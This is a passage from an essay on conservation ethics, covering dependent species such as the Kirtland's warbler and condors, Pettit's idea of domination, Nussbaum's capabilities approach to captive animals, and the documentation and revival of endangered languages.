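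The Michigan Department of Natural Resources' *Kirtland's Warbler Conservation Team addresses decline in songbird's population* (2025) reports that managers had expected a decline and know how to reverse it. They plan to cut some younger stands of trees and sell the wood as mulch or fuel. The population may still fall close to 1,000 pairs, or below, before it recovers.

### Condors and lead

California condors need more direct care. In 1987 biologists caught the last wild one, which left all 27 surviving birds in captivity. Releases began in 1992, and there are now more than 500 condors, over half of them in the wild. Condors eat carrion, including the remains of animals hunters shot, and swallow fragments of lead bullets. Field teams therefore trap them regularly to test their blood. Vets give poisoned birds drugs that bind the lead so the body can get rid of it.

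In 2012 Myra Finkelstein and colleagues reported that about a fifth of free-flying condors in California needed treatment for lead poisoning each year. In their models, the population's growth came entirely from intensive management, so the rising number of birds was poor evidence that the population could sustain itself.

California now requires lead-free ammunition for hunting, but condors also live in Arizona and Utah, where conservationists have relied mainly on persuading hunters to switch. Vets therefore still treat condors for lead poisoning caused by hunters' ammunition. The warbler similarly needs foresters because other people put out the fires that would renew its habitat. If humans vanished, both birds might well manage on their own, but the ferret would still face plague.

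### How custodians fail

Michigan's managers had money and experience and fully intended to succeed, but they still fell short. Other custodians lack the money. One estimate from the 1990s put the cost of managing occupied habitat for the roughly 60% of listed species threatened by invasive species or altered fire patterns at $32 million to $42 million a year. That is small for a national government, but funding for listed species has been too low overall and very unevenly distributed. In *Shepherding Nature*, Scott, Wiens and colleagues doubt that there will ever be enough money and public support to manage so many species, and they expect that society will have to choose which ones to leave without help.

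A custodian can also be unlucky. Several facilities kept *Aylacostoma stigmaticum* snails, but disease killed the last captive ones. Hurricane Hugo killed nearly half of the wild Puerto Rican parrots in 1989. In 2023 a hailstorm destroyed half of the jack pine seedlings at a nursery working for the Michigan agency.

Authorities may disagree about who should protect a species and how strictly. Wolves were abundant in the northern Rocky Mountains by 2005, but Wyoming's plan protected them from excessive killing in only a small part of the state. This helped delay their removal from the federal endangered species list in Wyoming. When the state later offered more protection, environmental groups sued, partly because it could truck wolves between populations if too few travelled on their own.

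A custodian's priorities can also change. Carroll and colleagues describe how the Fish and Wildlife Service considered moving wolves by hand compatible with recovery, yet treated the loss of natural movement between wolverine populations as a main reason to list wolverines. American Bird Conservancy's *The Rollback of the Roadless Rule Puts Birds at Risk* is part of a campaign to keep a federal rule that, by the group's account, conserves millions of acres of forest for a quarter of the country's endangered animals. The group has an interest in the outcome, but its campaign is needed only because a later government can withdraw the protection.

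### Needing help and being at someone's mercy

"Dependence" can mean several things here. Warblers needed young jack pine long before anyone managed a forest, but lightning fires produced it then, without anyone having to decide to. Today the birds also depend on the agencies' ability to provide it, which a hailstorm or a weak timber market can reduce. And they depend on the agencies' willingness, since officials who could plant the trees might decide to spend the money on something else.

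The philosopher Philip Pettit is concerned with this last relation. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not he uses it. His example is a slave whose kindly master never beats him or gives him an unwelcome order. Pettit considers this slave unfree, even though nobody interferes with him, because he lives as he likes only by the master's permission. To be free, he would need protection that the master cannot withdraw, such as a law he can invoke, and more kindness would not provide it. Pettit's idea is relevant to peoples whom governments have treated as legal wards, and Robert Sparrow has applied it to humans under a friendly AI.

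A person can depend on someone without being dominated by them. A patient may depend on the only surgeon who can perform an operation, but if the law obliges the surgeon to operate, the patient is not at the surgeon's mercy.

It is harder to say whether domination can be bad for an animal that cannot know about it. One reason to doubt this is that much of the harm to the slave depends on his understanding of his position. He watches his master's moods, flatters him and keeps his opinions to himself. A warbler that depends on the Michigan Department of Natural Resources does none of this, because it does not know that the department has power over it. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane also argues that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake, because they do not form and revise plans for their lives. On his view, confinement wrongs them when it makes them suffer or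 deprives them of something good.

The opposing argument is that domination does not depend on awareness. A man whose owner has hidden the ownership papers from him is still a slave. Animals also have preferences that a custodian can override. A zoo may move a female away from her companions because her genes are rare, and she has no way to object. If what matters is that another party controls her life and does not have to answer for it, then she is dominated whether or not she knows it.

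The case of the hidden deeds is less decisive than it looks, because the man could have found out and claimed his freedom. For a wild bird, the worry about domination seems to come down to risk. Suppose one population has a 1% chance each year of losing its habitat to a storm, and another has the same chance of losing it to a change of policy. The birds' prospects are equal. The difference lies in what people owe them, since people can be held to a promise not to change the policy. Zoo animals have a stronger complaint, but it is mostly about their keepers' constant interference rather than domination. Neither reason for discounting domination would apply to people, who can understand their position and make plans of their own.

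### Dependence that can end

Even a small yearly risk makes permanent dependence dangerous. A custodian with a 99% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake each year has a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years, but only a 37% chance of avoiding one for a century (0.99^100). Warning signs and second chances would improve those odds, but a species that needs care for a decade is still much safer than one that needs it indefinitely.

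A species can stop depending on its custodian only if it has a habitat where it can survive unaided. Red-cockaded woodpeckers in the south-eastern United States may take two years to dig a nest hole in a living pine, while people can make one in a couple of hours, according to WVTF's *How humans are bringing an endangered bird back from the brink* (2026). In Virginia, The Nature Conservancy has also bought 5,000 acres of forest, where it burns undergrowth and replants longleaf pine. If people only made holes, the birds would need new ones indefinitely, but a restored forest may eventually let them live without artificial holes.

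The animals must also still be able to use the habitat. Zoo-bred honeyeaters that sing the wrong song and hatchery steelhead that breed poorly in rivers are less ready for independence than their wild relatives, even in good habitat. A custodian who wants to keep independence possible has to preserve skills and wild traits that the population does not currently need.

Finally, somebody has to be obliged to end the dependence, because custodians may have little reason to end it if their jobs or budgets rely on it. The Endangered Species Act sets this goal by defining recovery as the point at which its measures "are no longer necessary". Scott and colleagues would let a species that still depends on care leave the list if an enforceable contract guaranteed that care. Officials could not easily drop such a commitment, which is roughly the remedy Pettit would want for the slave. Carroll and colleagues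 worry that this arrangement would remove the pressure to make the species self-sufficient. They want officials to distinguish threats that nobody knows how to remove, such as some invasive species, from threats that society leaves in place because removing them would be expensive or unpopular.

The test that led Michigan to close its cowbird traps is a good model for a custodian with this duty. Researchers stopped the trapping, measured what happened and found that the warblers could do without it, at least for now. The warblers also need young jack pine, and that help is harder to withdraw. Managers plan to let more of the pine regenerate naturally and are studying whether they can safely burn more forest, but people originally put out the fires to protect property.

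## The capabilities approach as a test of preservation

A custodian working to end a species' dependence still has to decide how its animals will live in the meantime, and some species may never become independent. The capabilities approach sets a minimum standard for those lives. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it to judge how well people are doing, and Nussbaum later extended it to animals.

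### What people are able to do and to be

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as travelling or being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity for a functioning, whether or not the person uses it. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the one who fasts could eat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, a capability depends on personal, social and environmental conditions as well as resources. A bicycle lets a woman travel only if she can ride it, the roads are passable and nobody stops women from cycling.

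In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The capabilities approach to welfare* (2023), Nussbaum uses South Africa under apartheid to explain why she and Sen rejected average income as a measure of welfare. The country ranked near the top of developing countries by output per head, although about 90% of its people were doing badly.

Sen uses capabilities only to make comparisons, while Nussbaum built a theory of justice on them. According to the Balzan Foundation's *Nussbaum Research Project Update 2025* (2025), she considers a nation minimally just only if it secures for every citizen a list of central capabilities up to a reasonable threshold. Each nation works out the details in light of its own history.

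Below the threshold, Nussbaum allows no trade-offs, so good health care cannot make up for a ban on free speech. If a government cannot bring everyone up to the threshold on every item, she calls the situation tragic. The people left short still suffer an injustice, and the government has to look for a way to fix this. Her example is poor Indian families who had to take their children out of school to work. Two states began serving a nutritious midday meal at school, so families gained food by sending their children. The philosopher Jens Peter Brune notes that other capability theorists would replace the threshold with equality or with priority for the worst off.

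Nussbaum's list for people has ten capabilities:

- Life: to live to the end of a life of normal length.
- Bodily health: to be healthy, with enough food and adequate shelter.
- Bodily integrity: to move about freely and be safe from assault.
- Senses, imagination and thought: to use one's mind, with the education and free expression that this requires.
- Emotions: to love, grieve and feel anger, without constant fear.
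- Practical reason: to form an idea of a good life and plan for it.
- Affiliation: to live with others and have their respect.
- Other species: to live in relation to animals, plants and the natural world.
- Play: to laugh, play and enjoy leisure.
- Control over one's environment: to take part in politics, own property and seek work on equal terms with others.

### What an elephant is owed

Nussbaum extended the list to animals in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) and *Justice for Animals* (2023). Chicago magazine's *Bless the Beasts* quotes the later book's principle that each sentient creature should have "the opportunity to flourish in the form of life characteristic for that creature". The list's headings are much the same for all species, but their content differs. Affiliation means a large pod for a dolphin and a matriarchal group for an elephant. Animals cannot vote or own land, so for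 them she interprets control over one's environment as legal protection and respect for their habitats.

A creature's species also determines what counts as a deprivation. Nussbaum (2006), in *The Moral Status of Animals*, compares a chimpanzee with a child who has a mental disability. The two may have similar abilities, but the child can flourish only among people, so society should make a great effort to help her communicate. A chimpanzee already communicates well with other chimpanzees and loses nothing by not learning sign language.

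Nussbaum does not treat everything natural as good. A tiger has no claim to kill gazelles as such, but it may have a claim to use its hunting abilities if it would otherwise be frustrated. The Bronx Zoo gave its tiger a large ball on a rope, with the weight and resistance of prey, and the tiger seemed satisfied.

In the 2023 interview, Nussbaum says that zoos should not keep elephants, dolphins, whales or most large predators. She is less sure about apes, because a large enough enclosure, such as the chimpanzee island at Arnhem in the Netherlands, may let them live much as their species normally does. She thinks many fish and smaller animals can live well enough in captivity, and that parrots can too because they live alone or in pairs. The parrot example is doubtful, since many parrots live in flocks, including the African grey, the species of the laboratory parrot she mentions. Her test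 depends on knowing the animal well, so she wants the lists to come from people who have lived with a species for years.

Her position on predators seems to have hardened. According to the lecture notes in College of Charleston's *Martha Nussbaum*, *Frontiers of Justice* allowed that many animals, such as tigers at risk from poachers, would do better in an imaginative, well-maintained zoo than in the wild under present threats. The two positions are compatible, however, because a zoo can be better for a tiger than a forest full of snares and still fall short of what people owe the tiger.

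### The argument against saving a species at its members' expense

Nussbaum's approach supports an argument about captive breeding:

1. People owe justice to individual animals, not to species.
2. They owe each sentient animal a threshold level of the central capabilities of its kind.
3. A benefit to something other than that animal does not justify keeping it below the threshold.
4. So keeping a species in being does not justify keeping its members below the threshold.

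Nussbaum defends the focus on individuals by defining injustice as wrongly blocking a creature's efforts to get what it wants. A species has no point of view and wants nothing. She writes in the 2006 essay that a species' survival may matter for scientific or aesthetic reasons, but that extinction is a matter of justice only because it usually involves harm to individuals. The claim that outside benefits cannot justify a shortfall follows from her refusal to allow trade-offs. If she allowed them, the survival of a species could still outweigh an injustice to a few of its members.

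The conclusion allows a good deal of ex situ conservation. Zoos may breed any species whose members can reach the threshold in captivity, and they may take in an animal that has nowhere better to go. If hunters have made a forest deadly for gorillas, a zoo may offer the best life available to a gorilla already alive, though Nussbaum would call the case tragic.

Breeding more gorillas for the same enclosure is harder to defend, even if the young gorillas have lives worth living and are no worse off for captivity, since they would not otherwise exist. A child born into slavery might not have existed otherwise either, but still has a complaint against the slave owner. A capability threshold sets what people owe a creature once it exists, even if it had no alternative life.

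Fatu, the last source of northern white rhino eggs, is a difficult case because she can't carry a calf, so collecting her eggs under anaesthetic doesn't benefit her. On this argument, the team may continue only if the procedures leave her above the capability threshold. She may well stay above it if she is anaesthetised only occasionally. If she fell below it, the team would have to stop, even if that meant losing the eggs.

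### Whether species matter in themselves

Holmes Rolston held that a species cannot be separated from its place, and that people have duties to species as well as to individuals. In his view, an animal carries its species' form of life for a few years and passes it on. Extinction, which he called "superkilling", destroys that form and prevents later individuals from carrying it. He thought a duty to a species could outweigh duties to individual animals, and he defended shooting feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, to save rare plants.

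Suppose a company painlessly sterilised every member of a species and gave each a long, pleasant life. Most people would think something terrible had happened when the last one died. Nussbaum could object that the animals had lost the chance to raise young, but that objection seems to leave out most of what was wrong. Newbrook, in *Justice, Environment and Virtue in Martha Nussbaum’s Capabilities Approach*, similarly finds that the approach gives little guidance on extinction.

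One response is to extend the approach. The political theorist David Schlosberg has proposed that species and ecosystems have capabilities too, and *Saving the Polar Bear, Saving the World* considers whether one theory can do justice to humans, animals and ecosystems together. But the claims of these groups conflict. For example, a healthy ecosystem may need wolves, which shorten the lives of individual deer.

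Nussbaum herself responds by keeping the value of species outside the theory of justice. People could then have strong reasons to prevent extinction, but they could not wrong any animal to do it, just as a city may not build a cathedral with forced labour, however much it wants one. This explains what is wrong with the company's plan without implying that a species has claims against its own members.

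Rolston's view also supports permanent captivity less than it first appears to. He valued a species' continuing life in the wild, which a zoo interrupts. He could accept hardship for a few captive condors because their descendants would fly free again. Without a prospect of release, a defender of captivity has to argue that an unbroken line of descent is valuable enough by itself to justify hardship for every generation.

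### Liberty and captivity

In *Against Zoos* (1985), the philosopher Dale Jamieson argued for a moral presumption against keeping wild animals in captivity. Captivity usually prevents them from gathering their own food and forming their own social groups, so zoos can be justified only by important benefits that could not be obtained in any other way. Of the four benefits he considered, he thought amusement was too trivial. Films could provide most of the education, and he suggested that empty cages with an explanation of why they were empty might teach people more. A few good zoos could carry out all the useful research. He found preserving species a stronger reason, but thought it supported large breeding centres away from the public. Even then, he objected to sacrificing "the lower-case gorilla for the upper-case Gorilla" by confining a few gorillas for the sake of the species.

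Jamieson's presumption applies to all wild animals, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Nussbaum's threshold is harder to override, but she doesn't object to confinement that keeps an animal above it.

Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, doubts that liberty matters to most animals except as a means to other things. He begins with two people who are content without it. Truman Burbank, in the film *The Truman Show*, has a pleasant life but does not know that his wife and friends are actors. A slave raised to want only to serve her master gets what she wants. Most people think both would be better off free. Cochrane attributes this to people's ability to frame, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, which others have taken away from Truman and the slave.

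Most animals have desires and act on them but cannot reflect on them. Cochrane therefore argues that breeding and raising a child to be a gymnast would wrong the child even if the training were gentle, but that breeding and training a horse for show-jumping need not harm the horse. He says great apes, whales and dolphins may be able to reflect on their desires, and suggests treating them with caution.

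Cochrane also rejects appeals to an animal's natural way of life, because behaving like a good example of its species may not be good for the animal. A stag that fights over territory may be a better example of a stag, but the loser may be badly injured.

Nussbaum can answer part of this, because she leaves harmful natural behaviour off her lists and bases them on what animals seem to value. But she also holds that even comfortable immobility would be wrong for a horse, an elephant or a gorilla, whereas Cochrane sees no harm in it if the animal neither suffers nor wants to move. The disagreement matters less for actual zoos, because many captive animals do show signs of frustration. Cochrane could also accept that liberty is useful, because keepers cannot foresee everything an animal will want, and an animal with space and choices can meet some of those wants itself.

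The philosopher Lori Gruen considers captivity in terms of dignity. Her essay in the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011) starts from human imprisonment, and she has since developed the idea of "wild dignity". People respect an animal's wild dignity when they treat its behaviour as meaningful to the animal and its life as its own. A chimpanzee in a dress may be healthy and untroubled, but the people laughing at it fail to respect it. Wild dignity explains an unease about displaying animals that measures of welfare don't capture. But it mainly concerns people's attitudes, so a zoo could keep the same animals in the same enclosures and still show them more respect.

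Some of the best-known defences of zoos appeared in *Ethics on the Ark* (1995), a collection by zoo professionals, conservationists and philosophers. Its pro-zoo contributors generally accepted that people have duties to individual animals, but argued that people also have duties to populations and species, which captive breeding can help to meet. Robert Lacy, a population geneticist, defended killing surplus animals when a breeding programme needs their places. Nussbaum's approach would rule out killing a healthy mammal for the benefit of the population. Jamieson, who also contributed, observed that parks and the best zoos were becoming more alike, according to College of Charleston's *Dale Jamieson, "Zoos Revisited"*.

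### Why contentment does not settle the question

An adaptive preference is a preference someone has formed to fit the options available. Sen pointed to a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which widows reported far less ill health than widowers, although the widows were probably worse off. They may have learned to expect little. A government that relied on these answers would spend money on the widowers.

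Captivity can shape animals' preferences too. Zoo-bred female honeyeaters preferred the simplified songs of zoo-bred males because they had grown up with those songs. Nussbaum thinks animals that spend their lives in small cages probably do not dream of free movement. We can infer from their calm that they are not suffering from the lack of it, but not that they would choose to live in a cage.

Someone who agrees with Cochrane could reply that the human cases are different. The slave could have formed plans of her own if she had not been raised to serve, which is a reason to look past what she now wants. A honeyeater has no such plans, and if we discount its actual preferences, we may be left with only a keeper's opinion of how a honeyeater should live.

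A fairer test is to let the animal try both options and then choose. This takes time, since an elephant from a bare yard may at first be frightened of open ground. If it still preferred the yard after months of access to a forest, insisting on the forest would be hard to justify. Without such a test, an animal's contentment is good evidence of how it feels but not of its other capabilities.

Adaptation also affects the standard itself. OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Animals* criticises Nussbaum's willingness to let animals adapt to new conditions, because it blurs the line between an unacceptable intrusion and a change that animals should get used to. Captive breeding makes this problem worse because it changes the animals. After 25 generations, laboratory rats had become docile and highly fertile in their cages. If caged life is now their characteristic form of life, a cage meets the standard,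 and a zoo could satisfy Nussbaum's test by breeding animals that need less.

Nussbaum accepts something like this for dogs and other domestic animals, which evolved alongside people and flourish with them. It would be strange to hold a pug to the standard of a wolf. But a zoo preserving a wild species cannot use this defence, because if its animals have changed so much that a cage suits them, the zoo has failed to preserve the form of life it set out to save.

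### Wild lives below the threshold

*Captivity, Liberation, Conservation, the Wild*, from the University of Zurich's clinic for zoo animals and wildlife, argues that animals in nature suffer harm every day, which is why zoo animals live longer on average. If most wild animals die young, hungry or sick, they too fall below Nussbaum's threshold, and it seems unfair to condemn zoos because their animals also fall below it.

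In the interview, Nussbaum says that no place is truly wild any more, because people control or affect everywhere animals live. In the African reserves she considers well run, soldiers keep out poachers and vets sometimes operate on injured animals. She also counts predation as a real harm, because a gazelle suffers just as much whether a tiger or a person kills it. But she opposes trying to stop predation on a large scale, because people do not know enough and would probably do more damage.

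Asterisk's *The Virtue of Wonder* objects that protecting every wild individual would require massive intervention. The difficulty arises even in small cases. When bighorn sheep in Yellowstone caught a natural eye infection, the National Park Service decided not to treat them, and about 300 died. That decision is harder for Nussbaum to accept than for someone who thinks our only duty to animals is not to harm them, because she believes people sometimes have a duty to help animals whose troubles they did not cause.

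Even so, hardship in the wild does not show that captivity is good enough, because both lives may fall short. A wild chimpanzee may lack health and safety, while a captive one lacks space and control. Nussbaum's refusal to trade one capability against another is a serious limitation in such cases, since it gives a custodian no way to choose between the two lives. Sen's comparative use of capabilities is more helpful, as it allows them to judge one life better overall without claiming that either is just.

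### Wild animals as sovereign communities

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka proposed a political answer in *Zoopolis* (2011). They would treat domestic animals as fellow citizens. Wild animals that live among people, such as urban foxes, would be residents with fewer rights and duties. Animals that live apart from people would form sovereign communities, with a right to their territory and to run their own lives. People could still help them, as one country may help another after an earthquake. Vaccinating a herd against an epidemic might be acceptable, but ending predation or taking over the food supply would put the community under human rule.

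Nussbaum (2022) prefers the language of citizenship, arguing in *Embracing a new philosophy that demands dignity and justice for animals* that people should regard animals as citizens with rights. She looks mainly to national laws to protect them. But the practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because *Frontiers of Justice* also gives weight to the autonomy of a species, and Nussbaum thinks that help for animals, like good foreign aid, should make them less dependent.

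Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that sovereignty protects a community's interest in its land and way of life, and that a community needs no parliament to have it, provided that its members can meet their own needs. This is their reply to the objection that animals have no governments, and that lions and gazelles on the same plain settle nothing together. Whether or not "sovereignty" is the right word, the idea gives people a reason to protect a group without treating its members as carriers of genes, which Nussbaum's focus on individuals does not. The reason applies to a herd with its own range and routes, but not to thirty animals in ten zoos whose matings a coordinator arranges.

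### The list applied to three kinds of preservation

The table compares three ways of preserving chimpanzees. The good zoo has a large island like the one at Arnhem. The managed reserve has rangers, vets and a guarded boundary. The archive has only frozen cells. The entries are judgements, and they would be different for a fish or an elephant.

| Capability | Good zoo | Managed reserve | Frozen archive |
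|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Mostly secure | Partly: disease, fights and poachers remain | None |
| Bodily health | Mostly, though many zoo apes are overweight | Partly: vets treat some illnesses | None |
| Bodily integrity | Partly: safe from poachers, but keepers control movement and breeding | Mostly, as far as people are concerned | None |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Partly: keepers have to supply most of the problems to solve | Secure | None |
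| Emotions | Partly: a transfer can break a friendship | Mostly, with some fear | None |
| Practical reason | Partly: small choices within a keeper's routine | Secure, as far as chimpanzees plan | None |
| Affiliation | Secure in a large, stable group | Secure | None |
| Other species | Little beyond keepers and visitors | Secure, including dangerous species | None |
| Play | Secure | Secure when food and safety allow | None |
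| Control over one's environment | Very little | Partly: free within a boundary that people set | None |

The zoo does best at protecting life and health, while the reserve does best at allowing most of the activities that make up a chimpanzee's life. Neither gives the animals secure control over their environment, because a custodian can redraw the boundary. If animals can be dominated at all, a custodian with that power dominates them in Pettit's sense.

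"None" in the last column means that a frozen archive contains no one who has capabilities, whereas for a chimpanzee in a bare cell it would mean that the keepers fail to meet the animal's needs. The archive therefore neither wrongs nor benefits anyone, and by Nussbaum's test a freezer full of cells from a lost species is no better or worse than an empty one. Anyone who prefers the full freezer has to appeal to the value of the species, or to the good that living animals might one day enjoy. Nussbaum attaches no ethical importance to larger numbers as such, so she gives little reason to bring those animals into being.

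Her test applies as soon as someone does so. A northern white rhino calf would have a claim to other rhinos to live with, elders to learn from and room to roam. If the people transferring the embryos cannot provide these, they could be bringing the calf into a life below the threshold for the sake of its species.

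## Recorded languages and spoken languages

A language, like a species, can end up surviving only in an archive. The archive may hold thousands of words and hours of stories, but people no longer talk to each other in the language. How much of it could come back depends on what people recorded and whether anyone wants to learn it.

### What a good record holds

Linguists long treated a grammar and a dictionary as the standard record of a language. *Documentary and Descriptive Linguistics* (Himmelmann 1998) separated two tasks that this practice had combined. Description analyses a language, while documentation collects the evidence, mainly samples of people using the language. Himmelmann's later chapter *Language documentation* defines a documentation as "a lasting, multipurpose record of a language". It should serve people not yet born, whose questions nobody can predict.

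The core of a language record is audio and video of people talking, from baby talk and gossip to rituals and political disputes. Linguists also record what speakers can explain about their language, such as which words are taboo or how they classify plants. Each recording needs a transcript, a translation and a note of who spoke, where and when. The whole collection needs a short grammar, a spelling guide and background on the community. Most projects also build a dictionary.

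Few records are this complete. Linguists can record far more speech than they can transcribe, a problem that Seifart and colleagues (2018) describe as a "transcription bottleneck". Recordings without transcripts are of little use once nobody understands the language.

### Whether children learn the language

A well-documented language can still be close to disappearing. UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003) assesses a language by nine factors:

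- whether parents pass it on to their children
- the number of speakers
- their share of the community
- where and for what people use it
- its use in new settings, such as broadcasting
- teaching and reading materials
- government policy
- the community's own attitude
- the quality of existing documentation

UNESCO warns against judging a language's vitality by any one factor or by adding up the factors' scores. But according to Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages*, most scholars consider transmission to children the key factor.

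*Assessing Endangerment* (Lewis and Simons, 2010) presents a scale based mainly on whether each generation passes its language to the next. The Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS) expands an eight-level scale by the linguist Joshua Fishman to 13 levels. The upper levels describe languages used in writing, schools, trade or government. The lower levels have different labels for languages in decline and languages in recovery.

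| Level | In decline | In recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 6a | Vigorous: all generations speak it and children learn it first | Vigorous |
| 6b | Threatened: only some parents pass it on | Re-established: some of a third generation of children learn it at home |
| 7 | Shifting: parents speak it but do not pass it on | Revitalized: a second generation learns it from parents who learned it at home |
| 8a | Moribund: only grandparents still speak it actively | Reawakened: children learn it in the community and in some homes |
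| 8b | Nearly extinct: a few old people know it but rarely get to use it | Reintroduced: adults reconstruct it and begin using it |
| 9 | Dormant: nobody can really speak it, but a people identifies with it | Rediscovered: adults learn some of it as a symbol of identity |
| 10 | Extinct: no people identifies with it | None |

A declining language's level depends on the youngest generation that still speaks it well, while a recovering language's level depends on the oldest generation that has learned it again as a first language. Two languages with fifty speakers each can therefore have opposite prospects if one is spoken only by elderly people and the other mostly by children.

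Ethnologue's 2026 edition lists 3,226 of the world's 7,170 living languages (45%) as endangered, according to the Indian newspaper Daily Thanthi. Glottolog, another catalogue, estimates that only 35% are safe, according to the University of Cambridge's *Can ancient dead languages save today's endangered languages?* (2025). Estimates differ partly because researchers use different thresholds for endangerment. A slightly earlier Ethnologue count, reported by the Greek news site in.gr, listed 463 languages with fewer than 100 first-language speakers and 110 with fewer than ten.

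According to research cited in *Refusing “Endangered Languages” Narratives* (Leonard, 2023), a language dies about every twelve weeks, not every two weeks as journalists often write. At the twelve-week rate, some 320 languages would die by 2100. UNESCO estimated in 2003 that dominant languages might replace about 90% of all languages by then, which would require losses to speed up more than tenfold.

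Some acceleration is likely, because a language can lose its last young speaker decades before its last old one. The University of Amsterdam's *More than half of now living languages endangered* (2018) reports around 600 languages that only grandparents speak, and only occasionally. If all 600 disappeared over thirty years, that would be 20 a year, nearly five times the current rate. The 90% figure also depends on what today's children and their parents decide to speak, which is much harder to predict.

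### What a record cannot hold

Himmelmann uses Hittite, a language of ancient Anatolia, to show the limits of a record. The surviving Hittite texts mostly concern government, law, trade and religion. Nobody knows how Hittite teenagers chatted, or whether a verb could come first in a subordinate clause. A scholar can compose a new Hittite sentence that follows every known rule, but no native speakers are left to say whether it sounds wrong.

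Better equipment would help only up to a point. Recording every conversation would require cameras and microphones everywhere, which Himmelmann calls totalitarian, so linguists must choose samples. A grammar and a dictionary leave out even more, and may not explain how to greet a neighbour or negotiate a marriage, which any adult in the community would know. Linguists can write down some rules about who may say what to whom, but speakers follow many others without being able to state them.

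A language that survives only in records cannot change to meet new needs. The American Academy in Berlin notes that speakers of any living language can coin or borrow words as they need them. An archive from 1700 has no word for a telephone. A linguist could invent one, but it would become part of the language only if speakers adopted it. Speakers also decide which old rules to drop.

### Four attempts to bring speech back

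Myaamiaataweenki, the language of the Miami people, fell almost completely out of use in the 1960s. Leonard, a citizen of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, writes that people began learning it again from historical documents in the 1990s and that many use it today. The documents include dictionaries that French Jesuit missionaries compiled around 1700. The linguist David Costa worked out much of the grammar from the old records, and Daryl Baldwin, another Miami citizen, learned the language and spoke it with his children at home.

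The last fluent speakers of Wampanoag, in south-eastern Massachusetts, died in the nineteenth century. The language has an unusually large written record, including a complete Bible printed in 1663 and letters, wills and deeds that Wampanoag people wrote themselves. Jessie Little Doe Baird helped start a project to revive the language in 1993. Her daughter, born in 2004, was the first child in more than a century to grow up speaking it.

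These two cases show that documents alone can be enough to start a language again, though the revived speech may differ from the old. Colonial spelling often left out differences between sounds, so linguists filled gaps by comparing related languages. The learners also grew up speaking English, with no fluent elder to correct them. On Lewis and Simons's scale, a language that children learn in a few learners' homes is at about the reawakened level, and it moves up only if those children raise their own children in it.

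Hebrew is the most successful language revival, but it started with much more than an archive. People stopped speaking it as an everyday language around 200 CE, yet Jews continued to pray, write and study in it. When Eliezer Ben-Yehuda moved to Jerusalem in 1881 to promote spoken Hebrew, many of the people he wanted to persuade could already read it. They also came from different countries and needed a common language. His son, born in 1882, is often called its first modern native speaker. UNESCO describes Hebrew as revived after the creation of Israel in 1948, but about 40% of Jews in Palestine already reported it as their main language during the First World War. Around nine million people speak it today.

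Modern Hebrew would sound odd to an ancient speaker. Its speakers use the old verb forms differently, many merge consonants that used to be distinct, and European languages have influenced its idioms and sentence structure. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann considers it so mixed that he prefers to call it Israeli. But Hebrew would also have changed if people had never stopped speaking it, so its difference from the ancient language is poor evidence that the revival failed. Children can use it for everything they want to say, which is a better measure of the revival's success.

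Māori has always had fluent speakers, although by the 1970s few children were learning it at home. From 1982, preschools called *kōhanga reo*, or "language nests", brought children together with elders who spoke to them only in Māori. According to Info Nexus' *Language Endangerment*, about 185,000 people, or 4% of New Zealand's population, said in the 2018 census that they could speak it. Most of them are not native speakers, so the figure overstates how secure the language is. Researchers who compared young speakers with recordings of people born in the nineteenth century found that Māori vowels had moved towards those of New Zealand English.

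The elders could respond to a learner, like the live tutors that taught captive honeyeaters their song. A child who heard the elders also picked up jokes, scolding and ways of being polite that nobody had thought to record. Archives were most useful here as a supplement, showing how pronunciation had changed.

A large archive may help learners less than linguists hope. *Documentary vs. descriptive linguistics in the study of Saami languages* examines the Saami languages of northern Europe, which have extensive collections of recorded speech and texts. It finds these collections useful for writing grammars and for revival, but less useful than supporters of broad documentation had expected.

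### Whether linguists should try to save languages

In 1992 the linguist Michael Krauss warned his colleagues that they might preside "obliviously" over the loss of 90% of their subject matter, as Undark's *The Last Word* recounts. The phonetician Peter Ladefoged replied the same year that linguists should record languages and lay out the facts, but leave the choice to speakers. He described a speaker of Dahalo, a small language in Kenya, whose sons spoke only Swahili. The father was proud that they had been to school, and Ladefoged asked who he was to say the man was wrong.

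Nancy Dorian, who had spent decades studying a declining dialect of Scottish Gaelic, answered him in 1993. She argued that parents often abandon a language because others despise the people who speak it, so their choice is less free than it looks. She also pointed out that the grandchildren, who have the education and security their grandparents wanted for the family, may regret the loss of a language they had no chance to choose.

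Ladefoged was right that outsiders should not tell a father to keep his sons poor for the sake of linguistic diversity. But parents rarely have to choose between a language and a job, because children can grow up with two languages. UNESCO makes the same point and adds that speakers, not outsiders, ultimately maintain or abandon a language. Linguists can respect that choice and still make it easier to keep the language, by training teachers or arguing for schools that use both languages. Recording the language also gives the grandchildren more options, whatever their parents decide.

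### "Extinct", "sleeping" and "zombie"

Krauss compared languages that children no longer learn to "species lacking reproductive capacity". Leonard argues that this comparison is misleading, because using a language is something people do, and they can start doing it again. Linguists had declared Miami extinct, but Leonard says it had only been "sleeping" for about thirty years. He objects that the word "extinct" makes it seem pointless to fund a revival and draws attention away from the governments and schools that pushed people to give up their languages.

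Lewis and Simons report that Ethnologue separated "dormant" from "extinct" after many members of ethnic groups wrote in to object. The change resembles IUCN's decision in 2019 to stop classing plants that survive only as stored seeds as Extinct, which suggests that the comparison with species has more merit than Leonard thinks. But IUCN considers whether people have the means to grow the plant again, while Ethnologue considers whether an ethnic group still identifies with the language, so a language can count as dormant even if hardly anyone wrote it down. Calling such a language "sleeping" respects the people who claim it, but may lead them to expect to recover more of it than they can.

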